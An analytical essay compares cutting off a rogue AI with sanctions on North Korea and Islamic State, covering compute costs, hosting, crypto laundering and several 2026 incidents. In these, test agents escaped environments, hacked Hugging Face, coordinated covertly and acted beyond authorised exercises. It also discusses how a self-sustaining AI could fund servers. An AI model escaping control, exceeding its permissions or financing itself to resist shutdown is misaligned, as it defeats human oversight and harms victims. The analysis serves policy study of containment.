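# How isolating a rogue AI would differ from sanctioning a state

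## Sanctions, rogue AI and what the comparison assumes

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of any person or organisation. To isolate one, governments would have to cut it off from the chips, electricity and network connection it needs to run, and from the money to pay for them. No government has yet had to do this, and the closest precedent is sanctions against states. North Korea, Iran and Russia have all kept buying foreign technology and earning foreign money under some of the heaviest sanctions ever imposed. This is limited evidence that an AI could do the same, because an AI is less like a state than it first appears.

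### How sanctions and export controls work

Sanctions are legal bans on trading with, paying or serving a named target. A government designates a target by putting a person, company or object, such as a ship, on a sanctions list. The main American list comes from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control. Its entries give aliases, dates of birth, passport numbers and, since 2018, cryptocurrency addresses, so that strangers can recognise the target. Everyone under American jurisdiction must then freeze any of the target's property they hold and stop dealing with the target. The same rules apply to any firm at least half owned by designated parties. The European Union and the United Kingdom keep their own lists. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every member state, but any of its five permanent members can veto them.

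Governments leave most of the daily work of enforcing sanctions to banks, which check their customers and the parties to each payment against sanctions lists and freeze or refuse any matches. This depends on identity checks to establish who a customer is. Banks and most cryptocurrency exchanges have had a duty to carry out these checks for years, but cloud providers have had much less of one. Banks keep enforcing sanctions because they fear punishment. In 2014, the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty and agreed to pay nearly $9 billion for handling payments for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients. American prosecutors could charge it because dollar payments pass through banks in New York. That makes dollar clearing a chokepoint, meaning a supplier or intermediary that a target can hardly avoid and that governments can reach.

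Export controls are rules that require a government licence to sell or provide certain goods or services abroad. The seller must work out what the item is, where it is going and who will use it. American controls still apply when the first buyer resells an item, and they cover some goods that foreign factories make with American technology. The weakness is that sellers mostly know only what buyers choose to tell them. A front company, which hides who is really buying, selling or operating, can place an ordinary-looking order from a third country and ship the goods on. Financial sanctions and export controls both depend on a bank clerk or sales manager recognising a target behind an unfamiliar name.

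Sanctions can serve two purposes, coercion and denial. Coercion aims to make a target change its behaviour, as when the United States and Europe cut Iran's oil income before the 2015 nuclear agreement. Denial aims to keep goods, money or services from a target, whatever it decides. A licence rule for missile parts, for example, is supposed to work even against a government that will never change its mind. People who call sanctions a failure often mean that coercion failed. A state that has kept its policy for twenty years has resisted coercion, but it may have paid several times the market price for its machine tools over those years, or gone without. A rogue AI might not respond to pressure at all, so denial is the relevant purpose, and much of the evidence about failed coercion doesn't apply.

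### What a running model needs, and who hosts it

A model's weights are the file of numbers that makes it up. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model, though the hardware is harder to get. DeepSeek's R1, a large model whose weights the Chinese company published in January 2025, takes up roughly 700 gigabytes. It fits on a single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which draws about 10 kilowatts at full load. A missile programme needs far more equipment than that. But to run thousands of copies or train a successor, the AI would need a data centre's worth of computing power (chips, and time on them).

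Someone has to pay for what a rogue AI needs to run, or the AI has to steal it. Hyperdimensional's *On the loose*, a September 2026 essay on AI that supports itself, treats running costs as the only limit on an AI's replication that is intrinsic to the technology, so any other limit would have to come from human institutions. The essay suggests online piecework as one source of income, but expects competition among agents to push the pay down to subsistence and many agents to turn to crime instead.

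An agent, meaning a model connected to tools so that it can act over many steps, need not hold its own weights. The software that steers it can send each step of reasoning to a company's model, using a paid account or a stolen access key. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped control, argues that this case is becoming the more important one, because theft of weights matters less and access to a provider matters more as more of a model's ability comes from computation at the moment of use. Frontier reasoning runs through a small number of cloud providers, and the study's interviewees had more confidence in watching traffic to those providers than in any other method of detection. But an agent leaves fewer traces visible from outside as it moves from the cloud to its own machines. Closing the account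 stops an agent that depends on a company's model, while an agent with its own weights loses a supplier but can still run.

The host is whoever operates or shelters the AI's machines. It may be a server owner who doesn't know that the AI has broken into a machine or rented it under a false name. Sanctions have almost no role in this case, because the owner will usually switch the AI off once told about it, and the difficulty is finding the machine. The host may also be a company that knows what it is running or deliberately avoids finding out. Governments can designate such a company, and then its landlord, bank and network carriers must decide whether to go on serving it. Some hosts may have motives other than profit. *On the loose* reports conversations with people, some of them well funded, who intend to release self-supporting agents as performance art or because they believe software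 cannot be dangerous.

The remaining kind of host is a sheltering state, which lets the AI run on its territory and refuses to act against it. This in effect gives the AI a territory, so isolating it again means sanctioning a state, with all the opportunities for evasion that such sanctions leave.

Some proposed arrangements fit none of these descriptions neatly. *Sovereign Agents* (2026), a paper on decentralised AI, describes agents that hold their own cryptographic keys, manage digital assets and pay for their own computing. They run on networks of machines contributed by many owners, inside trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot read. Blockchain developers say that no single party can shut such agents down. The owner of a machine in the network willingly rents out capacity but may have no way to learn who is using it,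 and so may host a rogue AI unwittingly.

### How close such an AI is

Researchers had a name for a self-supporting AI before the alarms of summer 2026. *Self-Sovereign Agent*, a March paper by Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), defines self-sovereign agents as AI systems that can economically sustain and extend their own operation without human involvement. Such an agent could begin innocently. For example, a person might deploy one for profit, or as an open-ended experiment in the spirit of early Bitcoin, and then lose interest or disappear while the agent goes on buying what it needs.

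The idea reached Washington's policy debate in late October with *Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control*, a report by Ben Hayum, Janet Egan and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a national security think tank. It is unrelated to the decentralised-AI paper of the same name. *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), an AI-written blog post and so a second-hand source, sets out the report's main claims. The report distinguishes persistent agents from sovereign ones. Both run outside human control, but a persistent agent pursues a fixed goal that can come to an end, while a sovereign agent pursues its own survival indefinitely.

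Hayum and colleagues list seven capabilities. An agent has minimal sovereignty if it can sustain its own hosting and revise its own directives. Expanded sovereignty adds acquiring resources, growing a distributed population of copies, coordinating agents, resisting shutdown and self-improvement. Sanctions and export controls could affect only some of these, chiefly hosting, resources and the growth in copies that depends on both. Hayum and colleagues write that if such agents "are not already possible, they will be soon".

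The recommendations that Hermes reports do not include sanctions. They are for AI companies to test for these capabilities, and for lawmakers to require incident reports and make those who release sovereign agents liable for the harm. Another is to create a public-private body modeled on the Conficker Working Group, the coalition of technology companies and researchers that formed in 2009 to contain a computer worm. In that model, infrastructure owners cooperate without designating a target.

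The evidence behind the warning comes mostly from security tests that went wrong. In the largest case, agents that OpenAI was testing exploited flaws in the company's internal test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by an outside contractor and two staff members of the AI-testing organisation, describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board.

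OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models entered outside systems. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. One model got into a production database, another published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real systems, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets, as Alspach reported in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (2026). Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. This is reassuring about the company's own testing and training, but a search of those logs could not find a copy running elsewhere.

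The UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with the usual safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). An agent built on an OpenAI model also acted without authorisation, though Scientific American attributes most of the behaviour to Mythos 5.

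Commentators disagree about how much to read into these incidents. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) argues that the word "rogue" is an anthropomorphism that makes good headlines and hides the real issues. That objection has some force for the Claude cases, which a configuration error made possible, but less for the Hugging Face hack, where the agents found their own way out. An analyst at Just Security calls the incidents warning shots, limited enough to learn from with little harm.

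None of these incidents involved an AI that kept itself running. The Hugging Face agents ran on OpenAI's machines throughout. They did not copy their weights or look for replacement computing power, as Hyperdimensional points out, and as a last resort someone could have physically cut the power. In CNAS's terms, they were persistent but not sovereign. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) sorts the year's events similarly: AI systems have broken into networks and out of test environments, but full escape remains hypothetical.

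As of late 2026, no AI is confirmed to have sustained itself independently. In June, Bollinger and colleagues judged that an agent able to escape and gather resources would need abilities that existing systems had not fully demonstrated, but that the gap was closing rapidly. By September, *On the loose* said the strongest systems might already have those abilities. The lack of a confirmed case is weaker evidence of absence than it sounds, because few people are looking. Bollinger and colleagues found that public sources alone cannot reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and that private companies hold the most revealing records.

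### From sanctioned states to an outlaw AI

Written out, the argument from sanctioned states has three steps:

1. States under heavy sanctions still obtain technology and money.
2. A rogue AI would be a similar outlaw, a target that governments had agreed to cut off.
3. Therefore a rogue AI would also obtain chips and money.

Step 1 is true, as North Korea's nuclear arsenal shows. Step 2 is too weak to support the conclusion, because being an outlaw does not explain how anyone evades sanctions. States evade them through particular means, such as diplomats who carry cash, government-owned banks, ports closed to foreign inspectors, and a neighbour that ignores violations. The conclusion follows only if a rogue AI has these means or others that serve the same purpose. That is a factual claim, and the analogy alone does not support it.

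A difference between an AI and a state can remove a means of evasion or a means of enforcement, and often it removes some of each. Showing that an AI lacks something states have is therefore not enough to show that it would be easier to isolate. If an AI has no territory, for example, every machine it uses is on some government's soil, where police can in principle seize it. In that respect, the AI is easier to isolate than North Korea. But sanctions officials also rely on a target's territory, which gives them a border to watch, ports to list and an address to put on the designation. They would have none of these for an AI without territory.

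The argument also assumes that obtaining some technology means obtaining enough. A state can stockpile technology and wait years for a part, whereas an AI stops running as soon as its only provider closes its account, although a copy of its weights costs almost nothing to store and could be run later. But an AI might need very little. Controls that stop nine shipments in ten would cripple most weapons programmes, yet could still leave a rogue AI with the one server it needs to persist. Whether denial works therefore depends on whether the aim is to stop the AI altogether or to keep it small.

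Step 2 also assumes that governments could designate an AI. A sanctions list works because a bank can match a name. *On the loose* proposes something close to designation for agents. Each would carry a lasting identifier, and those that commit crimes would go on a blacklist and have their assets frozen. The essay leaves open whether the identifier should belong to the single running agent or to the whole model family. A fresh copy might escape the listing if the identifier belongs to the single agent, but a family-wide identifier would also penalize every lawful agent built on the same model. The essay acknowledges that such a system is nowhere near existing.

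Six differences between a rogue AI and a sanctioned state seem to matter most, and each could cut either way.

| Difference | Why the AI might be easier to isolate | Why it might be harder |
|---|---|---|
| No territory | Some government has legal power over every machine it uses | There is no border to watch and no fixed address to list |
| No population | It has no citizens to run front companies or earn money abroad | It needs no food, fuel or consumer goods, and police have no officials or couriers to arrest |
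| No patron | No friendly state vetoes measures against it or trades with it | No government stands behind it for others to bargain with or threaten |
| Fast relocation | Each move requires new machines and new accounts, which leave records | It may copy itself elsewhere before a court or ministry acts |
| Digital channels only | It depends on intermediaries that keep logs and can cut access at once | There is no cargo to inspect, and stolen identities may pass online checks |
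| Commercially sold inputs | A few large cloud providers sell much of the computing power | Many smaller sellers exist, and an order for server time looks like any other |

A patron, in the third row, is a state that protects a target by trading with it, vetoing measures against it or declining to enforce them. This row is the least settled of the six, because an AI that starts without a patron could acquire one. A government might find the AI useful, or might see no reason to help its rivals track it down.

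The differences also affect one another. For example, moving quickly would help an AI very little if every seller of computing power checked identities properly, but a great deal if a tenth of them did not. No existing outlaw differs from a state in all six ways, so the evidence has to come from targets that share one or two of the differences: an armed group that lost its land, companies that rent out servers, a piece of software with no operator, a commercial chip under export control, and miners who had to move their machines in a hurry. North Korea is a contrasting case because it has the territory, population and patrons that a rogue AI would lack. Its methods of evasion show how much those three things help.

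## North Korea: what territory, people and patrons add to evasion

North Korea makes more money through digital channels than any other sanctioned state. Its hackers steal cryptocurrency, and its programmers take remote jobs under false names. The fullest public account of both is the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), which covers January 2024 to September 2025. The team, made up of the United States and ten friendly governments, attributes much of its evidence only to an unnamed member government, so outsiders cannot check all of it.

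By the team's count, North Korean hackers stole at least $1.19 billion in 2024 and another $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The US State Department later put the 2025 total at more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). IT workers earned a further $350 million to $800 million in 2024. Theft brought in about a third of the country's foreign currency that year, though this estimate uses the cryptocurrency's value when it was stolen and doesn't subtract laundering losses. Partly because of arms sales to Russia, North Korea probably earned more foreign currency in 2024 than it did before the UN tightened its sanctions in 2016 and 2017.

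North Korea has found ways to earn money online that sanctions haven't stopped. How far this applies to an AI depends on how much North Korea relies on its territory, people and patrons to earn that money.

### Territory

Foreign police cannot arrest a hacker who stays in North Korea. In July 2024, American prosecutors charged Rim Jong Hyok, a hacker in a North Korean military intelligence unit, over ransomware attacks on American hospitals (ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays). The charges have little practical effect while Rim stays in North Korea. The hackers therefore lose almost nothing when an attack fails, and they can try again the next day.

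North Korea's territory is also where its smuggled goods end up. Staff of Ryugyong, a North Korean IT company with teams in China and Russia, tried to buy drone propellers, batteries and cameras in China or ship them through the country. Such parts are of little use to North Korea until they cross its border, and that crossing is often the best chance to stop them. An AI could rent chips where they already are, so no shipment would have to cross a border.

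Having territory also makes North Korea's programmers easier to locate. The monitoring team published images of the buildings in Sinuiju, Rason and around Pyongyang where it thinks they work. Hardly any Western company would knowingly hire someone who logs in from Pyongyang, so the programmers connect through laptops that accomplices keep in countries such as the United States and Ukraine. An AI on a rented server in Virginia would already have an address that those companies would accept.

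North Korea's internet connection also runs through its neighbours. The Chinese carrier China Unicom, the Russian carrier TransTeleKom and a Hong Kong provider have worked on improving it. Foreign police can't enter North Korean territory, but anyone working online from there depends on companies that the Chinese and Russian governments could order to cut off service.

### Population

The monitoring team's estimates add up to between 1,450 and 3,200 North Korean IT workers in early 2025, with 1,000 to 1,500 in China, 150 to 300 in Russia, a few dozen in Laos and Africa, and 450 to 1,200 at home. Each has a quota of at least $10,000 a month, which is roughly what the average worker abroad earns. The best earn up to $100,000 a month. Workers may keep as little as 5 to 10 percent of what they earn.

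These figures don't fit together very well. Even 3,200 workers at $10,000 a month would earn only about $384 million a year, near the bottom of the team's range for 2024. Either there are more workers than the team counted (it calls its numbers conservative) or the upper estimate of their earnings is too high.

The state supplies the workers, assigns them to teams, each with a manager, and has its security ministry deter those abroad from defecting. But it can't give them usable identities, since a North Korean passport doesn't help them get jobs at American companies, so they buy or borrow other people's. Ukrainian brokers sell packages of accounts, including verified ones on freelance sites, LinkedIn, Payoneer and PayPal, for an average of $120 to $160. Some brokers rent offices where more than 50 laptops run at once. People who recruit Ukrainians to host these laptops describe the customers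 as Chinese.

An AI would enter this market with the same handicap as a North Korean and could presumably buy the same package. It would not need a workforce, because it could do the programming itself and run more copies of itself when it found more work.

But hired accomplices can be a weak point because many of them live where police can reach them. Christina Chapman hosted laptops in Arizona for workers who held jobs at more than 300 American companies. The scheme brought in over $17 million before Chapman pleaded guilty. In 2024, Polish police arrested Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who had supported at least 300 North Korean workers with laptops and fake accounts. Workers soon lost jobs with at least two American companies because they could no longer reach Didenko's laptops. North Korea has other brokers and a steady income to pay them while it recovers, but an AI that relied on a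 single accomplice might have neither.

Sanctions also leave room for a population to eat and keep warm. In December 2017, UN Security Council Resolution 2397 capped North Korea's imports of refined oil at 500,000 barrels a year instead of banning them, and a UN committee can approve exemptions for humanitarian aid. Smugglers can use this lawful trade to hide illegal cargo. Governments would have no reason to write humanitarian exemptions for an AI, so they could aim for a complete ban. But switching off a data centre to stop an AI would also cut off the hospitals and shops that use the same machines.

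### Patrons

Until 2024, a UN Panel of Experts investigated breaches of the sanctions on North Korea and published its findings. The sanctions have no end date, but the Security Council had to renew the panel's mandate every year, so any permanent member could end it by vetoing the renewal. Russia did so in March 2024, while China abstained, and the panel closed the following month. In October, eleven governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) as a replacement (MSMT, joint statement, 2025). In its first report, the team complained that the loss of the panel had weakened a system that Russia itself used to uphold.

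The veto probably did little to help North Korea steal cryptocurrency. The sanctions stayed in force, and hackers had already taken $290 million from PlayDapp, a gaming platform, the month before the vote. The veto matters more for dealings that Russia would rather keep out of UN reports, such as its purchases of North Korean weapons. By early 2025, Russian companies also had contracts for more than 40,000 North Korean labourers, some of them IT workers, although the Security Council had told every member state to send such workers home by the end of 2019. A Russian educational company sponsored student visas for hundreds of North Koreans who came to work.

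China helps North Korea evade sanctions mostly by leaving the people involved alone. North Koreans have laundered money through at least fifteen Chinese banks, often using accounts in the names of Chinese citizens, so the banks may not always know whom they are serving. Since 2023, members of the monitoring team have given China the names, and in some cases the passport and account numbers, of traders who turn stolen cryptocurrency into cash, but China gave no sign of acting on the information. It did, however, send home groups of up to a few hundred North Korean workers throughout 2024, and in March 2025 it arrested one over the alleged theft of Chinese military technology.

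The monitoring team thinks programmers who work from North Korea may earn about as much as those living in China or Russia. But those in North Korea rely more on foreign accomplices to find jobs and move their pay, which makes their schemes easier to disrupt. This rough comparison suggests that living abroad makes the income more reliable but not much larger.

### The Bybit theft, from intrusion to cash

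On 21 February 2025, hackers took nearly $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai. The FBI and the monitoring team attribute the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean state hacking group.

Bybit kept the coins in an offline wallet, and several employees had to approve each transfer using software from another company, Safe{Wallet}. Early in February, the hackers contacted a Safe{Wallet} developer, probably posing as recruiters with a coding test. Malicious code in the test let them into Safe{Wallet}'s Amazon Web Services account, where they altered the web page Bybit's staff used to approve transfers. The staff approved what looked like a routine internal transfer, but their signatures gave the hackers control of the wallet. The theft required skilled people, who could have worked from anywhere but were much safer in a country that wouldn't arrest them.

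After such a theft, the thieves launder the money largely with software that anyone can use. In the usual pattern the monitoring team describes, they first swap the stolen funds for bitcoin or ether, which are harder to freeze than coins issued by a company. They use services called bridges to move the coins between blockchains, the shared ledgers that record who owns what. They may also send the coins through mixers, which pool many people's money to hide whose is whose. Then they leave the money in wallets that only they control. When they are ready to cash out, they convert it to USDT, a digital coin that the company Tether keeps at one dollar.

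North Korea needs people to turn USDT into money in a bank. A private broker, usually in China, accepts the USDT, keeps a cut and pays out ordinary currency, often into Chinese bank accounts that North Koreans control under other people's names. The hackers widened their usual network because the Bybit haul was too large for it. A broker in Hong Kong had cashed out over $100 million by April 2025. A broker in Russia cashed out at least $60 million, including some of the Bybit money, and a North Korean in Cambodia helped move funds towards Hong Kong.

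The monitoring team states in one part of its report that the thieves had cashed out everything by September, but elsewhere calls this only "likely". The two brokers' known transactions total about $160 million, roughly a ninth of the amount stolen. How the rest became cash is mostly inferred from earlier thefts.

Tolerant governments mattered most at this stage, because the brokers and their bank accounts were in places where police could have stopped them but mostly did not. A government that wants missile parts must then find sellers and get the goods home, which takes agents abroad and more front companies. Since at least 2023, North Korean officials have also tried to skip the cash stage by paying sellers directly in the cryptocurrency USDT. One agent meant to buy an armoured vehicle this way for nearly $1 million. This shortcut may matter more to an AI than to North Korea, because some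 companies that rent out servers accept cryptocurrency.

Thieves cannot always spend the coins they steal. In March 2024, a developer who was probably a North Korean IT worker took about $62.5 million from Munchables, a blockchain game he had been working on. The services for moving coins quickly to other blockchains would take only about three ether at a time, a tiny part of the haul, and the official route had a 14-day wait. The thieves cashed out $6,220 and returned the rest the next day. They had a state behind them, but they seem to have lacked a plan for laundering the money, and the monitoring team thinks they knew more about writing software than about moving coins.

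### The Binance theft of October 2026

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. This was more than four times the amount stolen from Bybit. The FBI again blames TraderTraitor, and North Korea denies it.

Binance traces the attack to June, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. A developer on the team that builds Binance's wallets downloaded a tool the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but by then the hackers had learned who worked on the team. In September, a second engineer went through a fake job interview, which included a video meeting with the head of a company that didn't exist, and downloaded malicious code. On 20 October, the hackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's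 internal AI tools to take over the machines of two wallet developers. The theft started nine days later and lasted nearly four hours, while Binance tried to shut the hackers out.

The laundering was faster than after earlier thefts. According to Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, within days the launderers had made about 40,000 transactions through some 12,000 wallets, moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). Elliptic's co-founder Tom Robinson thought this was an automated system with people overseeing it, not an AI agent.

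Those people may not have been North Korean. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor hands stolen coins to Chinese launderers almost at once, for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers then bear the loss from any freeze. If Barnhart is right, the amount frozen is a poor guide to how much North Korea failed to collect. But launderers who expect to lose half of what they buy will presumably offer less for it, so freezes still reduce what the thieves earn.

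Companies and governments had frozen more than $2.7 billion by 12 November, and American prosecutors had court permission by then to seize or restrain over $1.2 billion of it, according to Associated Press' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency* (2026). Ten days later, about another $2.35 billion remained in wallets linked to the attack, according to an Elliptic count in Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026). The remaining sum, somewhat over $1 billion, had moved further on. Binance's first major recovery, in early December, was only $28 million, according to The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026). It isn't clear how much of the haul anyone has turned into cash.

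### Which steps an AI could manage

The table goes through the stages of the Bybit theft and judges how an AI without a state would cope with each.

| Step | What North Korea used | A rogue AI without a state |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving a developer | Patient hackers who posed as recruiters | Could do it alone |
| Breaking in and altering the approval page | Trained specialists, safe from arrest at home | Could probably do it alone |
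| Swapping, bridging and mixing the coins | Public software, and probably hired launderers | Could do it alone |
| Turning the coins into ordinary money | Brokers whom Chinese, Hong Kong and Russian police left alone | Could hire brokers for small sums, but would struggle with hundreds of millions |
| Keeping the money in a bank | Accounts in the names of Chinese citizens | Would need hired or stolen identities |
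| Buying goods and bringing them home | Agents abroad, front companies and a border that it controls | Would lose this, but could rent most of what it needs |

The first three rows are based on what AI systems have already done. The agents that broke into Hugging Face found and used security flaws without human direction. An AI could also fake a job interview. The Associated Press reported that the FBI blames North Korea for FaceStealer, a scheme that used deepfake videos and hijacked messaging accounts to steal $400 million in 18 months. Neither case shows that an AI could carry out a five-month operation such as the Binance theft from start to finish, but no step in that operation seems to require a human body.

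Brokers are harder to replace because the business depends on trust between criminals. A North Korean in Cambodia with close ties to the country's main intelligence agency regularly met an official of Huione Pay, a payment company that helped turn stolen coins into cash. North Korea is also a repeat customer that brings in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, so a broker who stole from it would lose future business and might have to face its agents. A broker who cheated an AI would risk much less. The AI could split its money among many brokers and test each with a small sum, but this would be slow, and each new broker would be another person who could talk to the police.

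### Does the digital income need a state?

North Korea buys much of what it uses for evasion, which supports the case that a state is unnecessary. It rents identities in Ukraine, and in 2025 its hackers leased ransomware from a Russian criminal group. Some of the people it pays live in the United States, where no patron protects them from prosecution. The hacking unit that attacked the hospitals uses ransom payments to cover its running costs, including rented servers. A rogue AI would have to do much the same, using criminal income to pay for computing power and that computing power to earn more criminal income.

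An AI would also need little money compared with what North Korea earns. If a rented H200 chip costs $3 an hour, an eight-chip server that can run a large model costs about $210,000 a year. Two average North Korean IT workers earn more than that. Even the $6,220 from the failed Munchables theft would have paid for about eleven days. An AI could keep running at this scale without a broker who handles hundreds of millions of dollars. If it could do the IT workers' jobs, it might not need to steal either.

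By contrast, nearly everyone in the North Korean operation works under some government's protection. The hackers can keep trying after they fail because no foreign police force can arrest them in Pyongyang. Binance says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026, and the people behind them remained out of reach there. Most of the programmers outside the country live in China, where the Security Council's order to send them home has gone largely unenforced. The operation turns large sums into spendable money mainly through brokers whom the Chinese authorities know about. The accomplices who were caught, such as Chapman and Didenko, lacked this protection, and the operation survived because a state could replace them.

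Having a state seems to matter much more for earning billions than for earning thousands. North Korea's record is therefore poor evidence that an AI could finance a data centre, because that would require converting large sums, which depends most on patrons. It is better evidence that an AI could keep a server or two running. But the AI could lose a server whenever the owner found out what was running on it, whereas North Korea's hackers can return to a country that protects them.

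Whether a rogue AI could use the same brokers as North Korea depends on why Chinese police leave them alone. If China is shielding North Korea, an AI without China as a patron would lose the brokers too. If underground banking is just hard to suppress, anyone with stolen coins can use them. Barnhart's description of criminal syndicates that buy coins for a percentage fits the second explanation better. So does the case of Huione Pay in Cambodia, which kept operating after foreign governments complained and the central bank declined to renew its licence. But China's silence after other governments handed over names and account numbers looks more like protection. Both explanations are probably partly true. China might also act faster against brokers who served a rogue AI, since it would gain nothing from protecting the AI and could easily become a victim. In March 2025, it arrested a North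 Korean who had allegedly stolen from China.

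## Islamic State: what remained after it lost its territory

North Korea has kept its territory, its people and China as a patron since UN sanctions began in 2006, so its record can't show what happens to an outlaw that loses such things. Islamic State, an armed group that grew out of al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch, lost all the land it ruled in Iraq and Syria within five years. It captured Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, in June 2014 and soon governed much of northern Iraq and eastern Syria. Iraqi forces retook Mosul in July 2017. A Kurdish-led force took Raqqa, the group's Syrian capital, that October and its last village, Baghuz, in March 2019.

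Islamic State never had a patron to protect it, and it was under UN sanctions throughout. The Security Council created the sanctions regime against the Taliban in 1999 and later extended it to al-Qaeda. Because its lack of a patron and the sanctions changed little while the group gained and lost territory, the effect of territory is easier to see.

### Living off a captive population

At its height, Islamic State ruled five to six million people and took a share of almost everything they earned or moved. *Financing of the Terrorist Organisation Islamic State in Iraq and the Levant* (2015), by FATF, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, describes the charges. Truck drivers paid a $200 road tax in northern Iraq and $800 in "customs" to enter Iraq from Syria or Jordan. Farmers gave up part of their wheat and barley, and rented back machinery the group had taken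 from them. Iraqi civil servants travelled to Kirkuk to collect their government wages in cash, and the group took up to half when they came home.

Oil brought in about as much as taxes. The group sold crude near the well for $20 to $35 a barrel, and middlemen resold it for $60 to $100. Several governments told FATF that some of the energy trade was with the Syrian government, which was at war with the group. The fields may have produced as much as 50,000 barrels a day. At the group's prices, a year's output at that rate would be worth between $365 million and $640 million, though the group burned some of the oil itself.

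That roughly fits the US Treasury's figures. In remarks summarised by the Washington Institute, Daniel Glaser, then the Treasury's assistant secretary for terrorist financing, estimated that the group earned about $500 million from oil and $360 million from taxation and extortion in 2015. It had also taken more than $500 million in cash from bank vaults in 2014, which it could do only once. Another Treasury official, Adam Szubin, put the bank cash at $500 million to $1 billion, according to NDTV's *US Says ISIS Has Made $1.5 Billion From Bank Looting, Oil Sales* (2015).

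ICSR's *Caliphate in Decline* (2017), a study from King's College London, estimates Islamic State's total income in 2014 at up to $1.9 billion, while some estimates go as high as $3 billion. The totals are uncertain because nobody outside could audit what was mostly a cash economy, but there is little dispute that most of the money came from inside the territory the group held.

### Why sanctions reached so little of it

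A financial sanction needs an intermediary that governments can reach. A shopkeeper in Mosul could pay a tax collector in cash, and the group could spend the same banknotes on fighters' wages in the city, without any such intermediary. Glaser called this a "qualitatively different challenge" from the usual work of cutting terrorists off from foreign donors and the global financial system. ICSR found no hard evidence that foreign donations were still significant, so there was little donor money to cut off.

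Governments closed the routes for moving money into and out of Islamic State's territory. About 90 Iraqi bank branches were in areas that the group held or was fighting over, and Iraq's central bank banned wire transfers to and from the branches the group controlled. The only bank with its headquarters in Mosul moved its operations to Baghdad. In December 2015, the Security Council passed Resolution 2253, which put the group on a par with al-Qaeda under the global asset freeze. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, Szubin called the resolution "very symbolically important" and also thought that requiring countries to report their actions had proved powerful.

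These measures mattered most where the group needed something from outsiders. Much of the cash it stole was in Iraqi dinars, which it would have had to exchange before spending them abroad. Oil companies had withdrawn their engineers and equipment, so at al-Omar, a Syrian field that needs water injection, the group could extract only a fraction of the potential output. The group's tax on civil servants' wages depended on Iraq continuing to pay them. Iraq ended that income later in 2015 by withholding the wages, which also left the employees without pay.

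Stopping the rest of the income took military force. According to WMAL's *U.S. Goes After ISIS’ Billion-Dollar Revenue Stream*, Glaser told Congress that air strikes on cash stores had destroyed "possibly" more than $100 million. The Congressional Research Service's *Counterterrorism Issues* reports that the coalition also bombed oil fields in eastern Syria that had supplied two-thirds of the group's oil, and that the group cut its fighters' pay. But the group was so involved in local trade that destroying its income would also have ruined the people living under it. The Soufan Center's *Despite Major Economic Losses Islamic State Still Threat* concludes that armies had to physically remove the group from the economy.

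### Money and manpower after the defeat

The table combines ICSR's and FATF's figures with later ones. The Soufan Center takes its 2017 figure from Forbes. The estimates of reserves come from UN reports, the earlier ones through Insight Threat Intelligence's *The state of terrorist financing, as seen by the United Nations*. The mid-2026 figure comes from *Counter-Terrorism* (2026), a briefing by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the council.

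| Period | Territory in Iraq and Syria | Money | Fighters there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | Rule over five to six million people | Income of up to $1.9 billion in 2014 | 20,000 to 30,000 |
| 2016 | 62 percent of the Iraqi part and 30 percent of the Syrian part lost by November | Income of at most $870 million | – |
| 2017 | Mosul and Raqqa lost | Income of perhaps $200 million | – |
| Years after the defeat | None | Reserves of $100–300 million, later $25–50 million | – |
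| 2025 | None | Reserves of about $10 million | Up to 3,000 |
| Mid-2026 | None | – | Up to 3,000 in Syria, low hundreds in Iraq |

Much of the fall from $1.9 billion in 2014 to $870 million in 2016 may reflect a one-time gain from looting banks in 2014 rather than the loss of land. If $1 billion of the 2014 total was looted bank cash, the group's other income that year was about $900 million, only slightly more than the maximum for 2016. Regular income seems to have fallen more steeply in 2017, when the group lost its largest cities. This fits ICSR's forecast that losing Mosul, the group's commercial capital, would do particular damage.

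Spending fell too. In 2015, FATF put the group's payroll at about $10 million a month, with fighters earning $350 to $500 each. By mid-2025, fighters received $50 to $70 a month, and not regularly, according to the UN's Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team, a different body from the one that follows North Korea (United Nations, 2025). At those rates, 3,000 fighters would cost about $2 million a year, plus small allowances for their families. The group also no longer has to supply millions of people with electricity and water. A reserve of $10 million could therefore last for years.

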